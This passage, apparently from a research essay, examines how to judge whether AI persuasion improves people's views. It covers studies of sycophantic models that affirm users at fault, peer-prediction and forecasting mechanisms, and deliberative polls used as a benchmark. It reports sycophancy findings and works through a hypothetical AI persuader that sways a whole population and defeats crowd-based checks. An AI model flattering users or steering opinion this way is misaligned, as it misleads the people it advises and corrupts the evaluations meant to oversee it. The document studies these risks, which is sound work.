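In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four newer models 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often a model cleared both parties. Random guessing would clear both 25% of the time. DeepSeek cleared both in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface, which developers use, and in 43% on its public website. In general, though, Klem and Peters found more sycophancy in the versions that the public uses. A tester who builds a panel from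 AI models should check which version of each she is using and give each model the case from both sides.

Mixing models would not necessarily remove the lean. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on eight models. The models cleared between 18% and 65% of the posters the forum had blamed, with an average of 42%. Pooling them would give a panel that is better than the worst model but worse than the best, and without the forum's verdicts the tester would not know which models were better.

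The forum's verdicts also have limits. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used the top comment on each post as a stand-in for the right answer. In a preprint of the later paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the human responses probably reflect American norms. A model that disagrees with the forum about whether a man should have skipped his brother's wedding may therefore be flattering him or applying another country's norms. Readers of the forum can also see each other's comments, so a thousand votes may carry only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

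The readers are still a valuable check on people whom an AI system has persuaded. In two experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 1,605 people imagine being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum. Some read an AI reply that affirmed what they had done, and others read one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves as 62% more in the right than the others did in the first experiment, and 43% more in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether the researchers attributed the reply to an AI or a person made no significant difference to these judgements.

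Participants also rated the affirming replies as better and trusted their source more, so a tester who asked only the participants would have preferred the adviser that moved them away from the outside readers' verdict. The readers could reveal this shift because they had never seen the AI's reply. But each experiment compared affirming replies with critical ones, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making participants doubt themselves.

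In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system, and those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right. No outside readers had judged these conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right.

The comparison with outside readers works best when their shared norms are a reasonable guide. Most people know a lot about how friends and relatives should treat each other, but they have much less experience weighing the claims of people who will live in 2300. If a thousand strangers told the woman to favour her neighbours, they might only be repeating the custom that her new argument challenges.

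### Turning a forecast into a question about reviewers

Some forecasters already use a panel's opinion in place of an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. People dispute what would count as AGI, so they might never agree that it had arrived. The institute therefore asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the members of its own Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would agree that AGI exists.

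It also gave the panel a definition. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of majority agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

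This makes the question answerable, because someone can count the votes. But a vote is a verdict, and the forecast mixes the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that panelists recognise it:

P(most agree) = P(most agree if AGI exists) × P(AGI exists) + P(most agree if it doesn't) × P(it doesn't).

Two forecasters could both put the chance that the panel announces AGI at 80%, but for different reasons. One might think that AGI has an 85% chance of arriving, and that the panel would announce it 92% of the time if it had arrived and 12% of the time if it hadn't. The other might think that AGI has only a 70% chance of arriving, and that the panel would always announce it if it had arrived but would also be misled into announcing it one time in three if it hadn't.

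A persuader could also make the forecast come true. A company that wanted the world to believe it had built AGI could try to convince panelists that its product met the definition. This is harder when researchers can test much of the definition by comparing the system with professionals at work, but a panel voting on the claims of people in 2300 would have no such test.

Replacing an event with a vote can also confuse the people who report the results. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. A forecaster who answers 30% for rapid progress might be quite sure that 30% of the panel will choose it and the majority won't, which is very different from believing that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers found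 an error involving this framing, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's membership is also unclear. The institute set up LEAP as a three-year survey, so for most of the years before 2100, forecasters have to imagine what a similar panel would say. They are predicting the opinions of people nobody has chosen yet, who will have grown up with the technology they are judging. Researchers can also pay people for predicting reviewers' answers, but that rewards good predictions without improving the answers.

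### Whether later reviewers would judge better

There are good reasons to prefer later reviewers to the people involved. They may know arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and they will know some facts that people now have to guess, such as what becomes of bequests after centuries. They may also have less to lose. Slaveholders had money and standing at stake when they defended slavery, and people today can judge those defences without risking either. The woman who rewrote her will may have defended it to an angry family and would find it embarrassing to change her mind, but a reader in 2100 could judge her decision without that embarrassment.

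However, later reviewers can have stakes of their own. If the question is whether people in 2300 have a claim on the woman's money, a panel of people living in 2300 would be judging their own claim. They might be right that she owed them something, but a court would keep them off the jury because they have an interest in the verdict.

Future reviewers may also have inherited the winning side's view. Suppose an AI system persuades most people that future generations count equally, and they write the idea into school courses and constitutions. Their great-grandchildren will probably approve, whether or not the idea is right. Reviewers might also have better arguments for the winning side than for the losing one, because more people will have spent their careers improving those arguments.

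A defender of later reviewers can fairly answer that people don't always keep the views they inherit. Many who campaigned against slavery had grown up in societies that accepted it. This suggests that, as in the example of the fifty-year campaign, a later generation that rejects what the persuader taught it gives much stronger evidence than one that approves. Agreement between communities that the persuader reached to very different degrees would also be stronger evidence than agreement within one of them. But if a handful of AI systems come to advise most of the world, a tester may struggle to find a community they haven't reached.

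## Can judgements be scored when no outcome will arrive?

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to think carefully by paying them for accuracy. The payment usually follows a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting exactly what she believes. With the logarithmic rule, she receives log *q* if she gave probability *q* to what actually happened. If she is 80% confident that world population will be lower in 2200 than in 2100, her expected score is

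0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*),

which is highest at *q* = 0.8. Exaggerating to 0.95 would lower it from −0.50 to −0.64. But nobody can calculate her actual score until 2200.

No outcome ever settles a counterfactual question, and using conditional forecasts instead can mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking forecasters how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying. Asking about a mandate imposed immediately, with everything else unchanged, avoids this problem but leaves no outcome to score the forecasts against.

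Peer prediction methods score people's answers against each other instead of against an outcome. The simplest version pays two people for giving the same answer. Someone who has read an obscure but decisive study would then do best to ignore it, because her partner probably hasn't read it. Several later methods try to reward her for using what she knows.

### Answers that are more common than people expected

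Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for her own answer and for the percentage of people she expects to give each answer. It pays for accurate predictions, and it also pays for the answer itself:

score for an answer = log(share of people who gave it / share that people predicted).

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A respondent earns money for giving an answer that is more common than predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

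Suppose a large group considers whether the money for a high-speed railway would have done more good in local transport. Everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if local transport was the better choice, and that 60% would say yes even if the railway was. Everyone starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, and then each person sees some evidence of their own.

Someone whose evidence favours yes should now put the chance that local transport was better at 60% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)). She should predict that 78% of people will say yes (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). By the same reasoning, someone whose evidence favours no puts the chance at 20% and predicts that 66% will say yes.

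| Which was really better | Say yes | Average prediction of yes | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The railway | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| Local transport | 90% | 77% | +0.16 | −0.83 |

A person whose evidence favours "no" expects two-thirds of the group to disagree with her. She still expects to earn 0.17 by saying "no" and to lose a little over 0.1 by saying "yes", so she has a reason to answer honestly.

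*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) sets out Prelec's guarantee and its assumptions. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium has a higher average score for answers. The guarantee requires a large group whose members start from the same probabilities and whose evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Even then, if everyone agreed to swap yes and no in their answers, their scores would be exactly the same.

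The same two questions can also produce a single answer from the group. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) recommends choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which more people give than the group predicted. In the table, a majority vote picks yes in both rows. The surprisingly popular answer is no in the first row and yes in the second, which is right both times.

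Prelec and colleagues tested this rule on 490 items with known answers, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for the state capitals but 14% for a set of general knowledge questions. They also suggest using the rule for counterfactuals and for historical and legal disputes, but they caution that it selects the best answer given the available evidence, so the answer may be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

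The rule also works only if people have some idea of how opinion would depend on the truth. That is reasonable when the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because people who know it isn't can guess that many others think it is. It's much harder to estimate how many people would believe that future generations have an equal claim on us if that were true, and how many would believe it if it were false. If there is no truth advantage on this question, the two numbers are the same, and the true answer has no tendency to be surprisingly popular. The rule would still produce an answer, but that answer would reflect errors in people's predictions.

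A related method in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) infers the true answer from people's beliefs about one another's beliefs. It then pays people for their first-hand judgements using an ordinary scoring rule, with the inferred answer in place of the outcome.

### Forecasting another team's forecast

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which divides forecasters with strong records into separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. She expects the other team to forecast well, so her best guess about its median should be close to her best guess about the truth.

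This doesn't always follow. In one of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, look up a figure of 100 million, or build careful models and say 500 million. Each of these is an equilibrium, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

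Someone with unusual information may also be tempted to leave it out. Suppose a forecaster finds a useful article in a language that few people read. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so she should use it. But on a small team that doesn't share what it finds, she might do better by ignoring the article.

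Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known within weeks, such as the price of oil on 30 June 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy, another on how closely they matched the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the third entered a lottery. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy and reciprocal scoring groups did not differ significantly on this measure. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

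The result is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test judgement without outcomes. The organisers paid the 17 superforecasters on the panel for accuracy, so the target was still tied to outcomes. Nobody on either team would expect an outcome on a question about 2200, and the experiment can't show whether a panel would work as hard or judge as well without one.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, which could be roughly checked. In August 2020, their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths. The official count was just under 379,000.

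Other projections made at about that time were similar, so the scoring method probably wasn't to blame. More likely, forecasters everywhere relied on much the same evidence. Still, independent teams can agree closely about policies and make the same serious error about the epidemic. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference was small on average.

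In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively. For these forecasts, nobody can repeat the check against the official count in time.

### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders when an event happens or fails to happen. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) replace the event with the market's own final prediction. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and give a probability of their own. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives

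*r* log(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀)),

where *q* is her report, *q*₀ is the report before hers and *r* is the final one. If she moves the market from 50% to 60% and it closes at 80%, she earns 0.10. If it closes back at 50%, she loses 0.02. Someone who repeats the previous prediction earns nothing, so a group can't profit by lazily agreeing on a number.

She might be tempted to exaggerate to sway the final trader. The flat fee addresses this by ensuring that her pay never depends on someone who comes shortly after her. With enough people in between, each adding their own evidence, she has too little influence on the last prediction to profit from exaggerating. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that honest reports combine everyone's information into one prediction. They consider the other equilibria less plausible.

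They call for experiments to test the mechanism, and evidence from ordinary markets is a poor substitute. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their success is weak evidence of how people trade when they know no result is coming.

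The guarantees of all these methods are narrower than they may sound:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | Honesty is an equilibrium | A large group with the same starting probabilities; independent evidence |
| Surprisingly popular answer | The answer best supported by the group's evidence | People know how opinion would split in each case |
| Reciprocal scoring | Giving one's best estimate is an equilibrium | Separate teams; unbiased, independent evidence; some forecasters known to work hard |
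| Self-resolving market | Honesty is an equilibrium; the final prediction combines everyone's information | Rational traders with the same starting probabilities; independent evidence; enough later traders |

An honest report can still be wrong, and combining misleading evidence correctly still gives a misleading answer.

### Language models as the peers

Researchers have begun to apply peer prediction to language models, whose answers people can't always check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that models' peer prediction scores rose with their accuracy across subject areas. Larger models also scored higher across 85 subject areas, but this is weaker evidence because it supports the method only if larger models reason better.

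*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to train models not to tell users what they want to hear. It describes an honest respondent's reward as the average amount her answer shifts a peer's belief about the truth. It scores responses in groups of 64, whereas the formula it takes from Prelec is for an infinite population. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) uses a simpler form of peer evaluation, in which models rank each other's anonymised answers and their own.

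Blind spots that models share are a particular problem for these methods, which assume independent evidence. Each model's answers can faithfully reflect what it has learned and still match what the other models would predict.

### When one persuader has reached everyone

Suppose that the railway in the earlier example really was the better choice. Before anyone answers, an AI system argues to every respondent that local transport would have been better. It persuades three-quarters of the people who would have said no, so 90% now say yes. These converts sincerely believe their new answer and treat the AI's argument as ordinary evidence, so they predict other people's answers just as any other yes-voter would.

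The group now gives the figures in the second row of the first table, with 90% saying yes and an average prediction of 77%. An unpersuaded group would give the same figures if local transport really had been better, so no analysis of the answers and predictions can distinguish the two cases. The surprisingly popular answer is yes, which is wrong. The truth serum scores each convert +0.16 and everyone who kept the right answer −0.83.

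The result can change if participants allow for the persuader when they predict one another's answers:

| The railway was better, and | Say yes | Average prediction of yes | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody met the AI | 60% | 73% | No |
| everyone met it and nobody allows for it | 90% | 77% | Yes |
| everyone met it and thinks it converts half of those who would say no | 90% | 88% | Yes |
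| everyone met it and knows it converts three-quarters of them | 90% | 94% | No |

In the last row, the method recovers the right answer from a group where nine out of ten people are wrong. These people expect the AI to have produced even more agreement than it did, and the method treats the shortfall as evidence against yes. So disclosure could help without changing anyone's mind. But it would have to include a good estimate of how persuasive the AI is. If people underestimate its power, as in the third row, the result is wrong again.

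Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. If the AI moves both teams' estimates by the same amount, each team still predicts the other well and gets paid. A forecaster who discovers that the AI's main source was fabricated might even earn more by keeping quiet, if she doubts that the other team has noticed.

A self-resolving market can reward traders for overreacting to an AI's argument. Suppose ten traders have all heard the same argument and have no other evidence. The argument justifies moving from even odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. If each trader mistakes the earlier reports for independent evidence, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the tenth report is 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 98%. Every trader whose pay depends on that final report profits from having raised the price.

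The most direct way to reveal the shift is to keep some participants away from the AI. If a tester let a randomly chosen half of the group interact with it, she would find 90% of that half saying yes, compared with 60% of the other half. With a hundred people in each half, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. A shift of three points would be much harder to detect. She would need more than 4,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level.

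She could tell from the gap that the AI had moved people, but not whether it had moved them towards the truth. She could add a third group that hears the AI argue for the railway. If the AI moves this group just as far towards the railway, its success with the second group is weak evidence for local transport. If it moves them much less, the case for local transport may be stronger, or just easier to make appealing.

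The other two methods can also use unexposed people. Srinivasan and colleagues describe running two isolated markets on the same question and scoring traders in one against traders in the other. They prefer a single market because each of two markets would gather only half of the information. When an AI is trying to persuade traders, it might be worth losing some information to keep one market the AI hasn't reached and compare its price with the other market's.

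In reciprocal scoring, the organisers could pay forecasters who have seen the AI's arguments to predict the judgements of a team that hasn't. This would remove the reward for repeating the AI's bad arguments, but also for using its good ones, unless the forecasters expected the other team to think of those unaided.

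## Can public deliberation supply the standard?

Comparing people who have used an AI system with people who haven't can show that the system changed opinions, but not whether it improved them. A deliberative poll might help assess whether it did. Its organisers give a random sample of the public balanced information, opposing arguments and time to discuss them, then measure how opinions change. If an AI system shifts opinions in the same direction as the deliberation did, that is some reason to think its influence was good.

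### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers first poll a random, representative sample on an issue, then invite its members to discuss the issue for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials and talk in small groups with trained moderators. Each group draws up questions for competing experts and political leaders. Participants then answer the original poll again. Organisers have run more than 150 of these events in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

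Opinions can change a lot in a weekend. At a 2007 poll in Sofia, the share of participants who thought Roma people should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%. At a British poll in 2010, support for fully disclosing politicians' and officials' communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%.

The lab describes such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if people were more informed and engaged. Nobody can check this counterfactual directly, and the figures don't show whether the changes were improvements. Many readers will think the participants in Sofia became wiser about segregation, but over the same weekend, agreement that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60% to 69%. The procedure is the only basis for trusting both results or neither.

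### Comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use the opinion changes in deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence. They argue that people who disagree about which views an AI system should lead its users toward might still agree on what counts as a fair way to change someone's mind. Their standard comes from four American polls, in which 2,460 people considered 65 proposals.

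| Poll | Participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets; alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked-choice voting; how easy voting should be |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 other Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's V3.1. Each participant had a 75% chance of being asked to discuss the topic. Those who weren't asked to formed a control group and talked about travel.

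In the discussion group, the models were instructed only to keep their name and maker secret, not to persuade. Participants read that the conversation was a chance to explore their own views. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had one said it had changed their views.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after an AI conversation with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go together, both for the proposals on American policy (*p* = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (*p* = 0.01). A *p*-value of 0.02 means that if the changes were unrelated, an association this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They found no evidence of an association in the control group (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). The comparison with the control group was necessary because more than half of the proposals were about chatbots,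 and merely using one might have changed people's opinions of them.

The control result is weaker evidence than it may look because the control group was about a third of the size of the discussion group. The random error in its averages was therefore about 1.7 times as large, and the test could have missed a modest association. Testing directly whether the association was stronger in the discussion group would be more informative than running two separate tests. Three of the proposals also recommend ranked-choice voting, for local, state and congressional elections, so they give less information than three unrelated proposals would. Still, it is encouraging that models with no instructions about the polls moved opinion in a broadly similar way on two very different sets of questions.

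### What a matching change leaves out

The changes in opinion produced by an AI system can correlate closely with those produced by deliberation and still differ in size and direction. Suppose deliberation changed average support for four proposals by +1, +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, and an AI system changed it by +2, +1.5, +1 and +0.5. The correlation is perfect, but the AI raised support for the fourth proposal, while deliberation lowered it. A tester should therefore compare the size and direction of each change as well as the correlation.

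Averages can also match while the people behind them move differently. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Overall average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| After a deliberative poll | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| After AI conversations | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 5 |

Support rises by half a point in both cases, but only deliberation brings the parties together. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls (*p* = 0.02) but didn't change detectably after AI conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the original polls and widened slightly after AI conversations, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

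The researchers suggest, but haven't confirmed, that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. A simpler possibility is that participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, while chatbot users don't. Either explanation would matter for an endorsement test, because people may readily approve of an adviser that doesn't challenge their existing loyalties.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt's central claim is that an AI system's influence on a user should resemble the influence a deliberative poll would have had on that same user. But nobody knows how a particular user would have responded to a poll she didn't attend. The researchers found that the association held within political parties and among people with similar starting views, which brings the comparison closer to the individual, but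 it still compares averages.

The study also didn't test whether people endorsed their changes of mind. Participants reported whether the conversation had changed their views, and whether they found the chatbot accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Someone could answer yes to all of these and later regret the change. The study didn't test whether the models gave good reasons, either. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move users in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend also testing whether models increase belief in true information and represent different viewpoints fairly.

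It isn't yet clear whether this comparison would detect a bad adviser. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, although users rated some of them, such as DeepSeek, much more highly than others. All six were commercial models in their default state. A useful next step would be to test a model instructed to mislead people or to favour one party. If its effects matched the polls just as well, a tester could learn very little from a good match.

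Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach could penalise good influence. A model might draw on a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out, and so lead people to different views from those that deliberation produced. They recommend investigating large differences one by one, and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the model's developer. Partly because of this risk, they warn developers against using similarity to the polls as a training target. They consider a correlation near or below zero concerning, but don't claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal.

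The researchers mention several limits of the polls themselves. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants in both the polls and the AI experiment were American. Results also go out of date. For example, the researchers left out immigration because relevant information had changed in the few years since the latest poll.

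Kroner Dale and colleagues add that they have to assume another random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. Large samples make this more plausible, but as with any panel, size can't make up for an omission in the briefing everyone reads.

### Group polarisation and unequal voices

Some critics doubt that discussion improves opinions. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) argued that groups tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. People who favour gun control, for example, will probably favour it more strongly after talking to each other. He gave two main reasons: members adjust their positions to keep their standing in the group, and they hear a limited pool of arguments that mostly supports what they already think. The second reason can apply even if everyone is sincerely trying to find the truth.

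Deliberative polls are a partial exception, as Sunstein recognised. In an English poll on crime, the share of participants who thought imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. In an American poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36% to 57%. On other questions, participants came to hold their original views more strongly. Sunstein thought that much of Fishkin's data fitted his theory, but he still wrote in the published version of his article (Sunstein 2000) that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise. He attributed this to the organisers supplying arguments that participants might not have thought of.

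Fishkin's group has since examined 21 deliberative polls, which included 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. On average, a group's view moved slightly towards the middle of the scale. It moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases. Differences within groups narrowed in about 60% of cases, but by very little. Individual participants did change their minds, with the typical answer moving by a fifth of the length of the scale.

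This is a good reply to the charge that discussion always makes groups more extreme, but it doesn't show that the groups moved towards better answers. Sunstein points out that presenting both sides equally should itself shrink large majorities. If one side has a much better case, equal treatment could lead people away from it. Organisers try to include only reasonable views, and Sunstein thinks they can often recognise these without knowing which view is right. They may be able to do so for tax rates, but it is harder for what people owe to those who will live in 2300, where philosophers disagree about which positions are reasonable.

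*Beyond Polarization* (2026) provides somewhat more direct evidence. It reports that opinion change after deliberation is related to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which suggests that the quality of the arguments may explain some of the change. But the association varied with how researchers measured argument quality. People may also have been persuaded by something that tends to accompany good reasoning, such as a confident speaker, rather than by the reasoning itself.

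The political scientist Lynn Sanders raised a different objection in "Against Deliberation" (1997). People with more education or higher status may speak more and get a more respectful hearing. A preference for calm, abstract argument can also disadvantage people who would argue through personal testimony or with visible anger. Deliberation might then make the opinions of the privileged look fair.

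Fishkin's team tested part of this by checking whether groups moved towards the initial views of men or of participants with more education or income. The groups did so slightly less than half of the time. An earlier analysis found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke about the same amount. These results count against the idea that privileged participants usually win people over. They don't fully answer the complaint about which kinds of speech people take seriously, because everyone's opinions might have moved differently if the rules or the briefing had made room for other kinds.

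On some questions, the people with the most at stake can't take part. A poll on what we owe to future generations could include a random sample of everyone alive, but nobody from 2300. Moderators could ask participants to imagine what those people would say, though participants might imagine them wanting whatever the briefing suggests.

How much these criticisms matter depends on why someone wants to use deliberation. Sunstein says it might be a good way to find the right answer, or a fair way to make a decision that everyone has to live with, and his doubts are mainly about the first. Hewitt and colleagues appeal to both reasons. They call deliberative polling procedurally legitimate and say that the models' influence seems broadly desirable for people's knowledge and beliefs. Fairness is a strong reason for a government to consider the results before it sets a tax, but a much weaker reason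 for a woman to rewrite her will, because she doesn't need the public's permission to make an unusual choice about who inherits her money.

### Whether the polls are independent of AI

The six models couldn't have influenced participants in the four polls, which ended by 2023, before any of those models existed. That gives the polls a clear advantage over most of the evidence considered so far. Some participants in the 2023 poll may have used earlier chatbots, but the polls on taxes and climate took place before ChatGPT's release.

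The influence may have run the other way. The lab publishes its briefing materials, and newspapers and researchers have written about the results. The models may have learned from some of this text and from the public debate that the briefings summarise. If they repeated the briefings' arguments to users, we would expect the two sets of changes to match, and any mistake in the briefings would affect both. The match would then be weaker evidence that either set is right. Hewitt and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how much of the association arose this way. A tester could find out more by holding a new poll with unpublished materials and testing models whose training had already ended.

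Future polls will be less independent of AI. Kroner Dale and colleagues say their method needs a continual supply of new polls, but many participants will already have asked AI systems about politics, as will some of the experts and the people who write the briefings.

Suppose average support for a policy would be 5 out of 10 without AI, and a good deliberation would raise it to 6. A poll held before AI systems were common would record a change of +1. Now suppose AI systems have since raised support to 7. If deliberation still brought people to 6, a new poll would record −1, and we would be right to suspect a model that kept raising support. But if the participants, experts and briefing writers had all absorbed the AI systems' arguments, deliberation might raise support to 8, and the same model would appear to match the standard.

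So a tester has to choose between old polls, which are increasingly out of date, and new ones, which are less independent of current models. Asking participants how much they use AI would help only a little, because heavy users differ from other people in many ways. Randomly assigning some participants to avoid AI for several months beforehand would be better, though it wouldn't remove what they had already learned from AI or heard from friends who use it.

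Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to replace some of the people in the AI experiments with simulated users, because running thousands of conversations for every new model is expensive. They would test each model on simulated users first and bring in real ones only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulation against experimental data. This is sensible for screening, but simulated users might not reveal a form of influence that works only on people.

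*Can LLMs deliberate?* gives some reason for caution about simulating users. It reports that deliberation brings people's views closer together but spreads the views of language models in a group further apart. The models also expressed a much narrower range of perspectives, scoring 6.5 on a measure of diversity compared with 18.8 for people. Simulating one user in a conversation is a different task from simulating a group. But the spread of opinion is one way AI conversations already seemed to differ from deliberative polls, so a simulation that gets the spread wrong could hide that difference.

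## On questions of value, is there anything beyond endorsement to get right?

A forecast of the world's population in 2200 can be wrong even if everyone who thinks carefully about it endorses it. Values may be different, because on some theories the woman's belief that people in 2300 have as strong a claim on her as her neighbours do is correct if she would hold it after the right kind of reflection. An endorsement test would then be an attempt to measure what makes her belief correct.

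Let *e*\* be the verdict she would reach under ideal conditions, and *e* the verdict she actually gives after a month's delay or a debriefing. For a forecast, *e*\* can differ from the truth, *w*. On these theories, *w* is *e*\* for questions of value, so a tester only has to worry about the gap between *e* and *e*\*. That gap could still be very large.

### Three accounts of what makes a value judgement correct

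Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains that a desire is rational in this sense if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, which needs no therapist, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that might affect the desire, drawing on the science of her day, other public evidence and logic. Brandt also called the process "value-free reflection" because it relies on facts and logic, without praise, moral language or anyone's prestige. It would not include a chatbot arguing for a conclusion.

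In Peter Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she considered her situation as an ideal adviser, "fully and vividly informed" and free of mistakes in reasoning. The adviser's own wants don't count directly. A fully informed self would have no use for a map, but she would want her lost, ordinary self to look for one. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton requires full information, whereas Brandt requires only established facts. Nobody has full information, but a tester could at least try to assemble the established facts.

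Both definitions cover what is good for a person, but not what she owes to others. Railton builds an account of moral rightness on his, as Loeb (1995) notes. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith deals directly with reasons for action, arguing that someone has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. He expects all fully rational people to converge on the same answer. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no moral facts of the kind people usually have in mind.

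According to Sharon Street's constructivism, a value judgement is true for a person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the person's other value judgements. Street wrote in 2006 that if two communities use "good" differently, there is "no standard independent of all of our and their evaluative attitudes" to decide between them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes this passage. Street accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a perfectly consistent sadist might have no reason to stop.

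Realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, so even ideal reflection could end in a mistake. Street's best-known argument against them is that evolution shaped people's values to help them reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this had also led people to the truth about what is good. The realist David Enoch replies that evolution favoured valuing survival, and survival is usually good, so the match needn't be a coincidence. Critics answer that his defence of value judgements assumes one, namely that survival is usually good. An AI persuader raises a similar worry on a shorter timescale, since it may change people's values for reasons that have nothing to do with which values are right.

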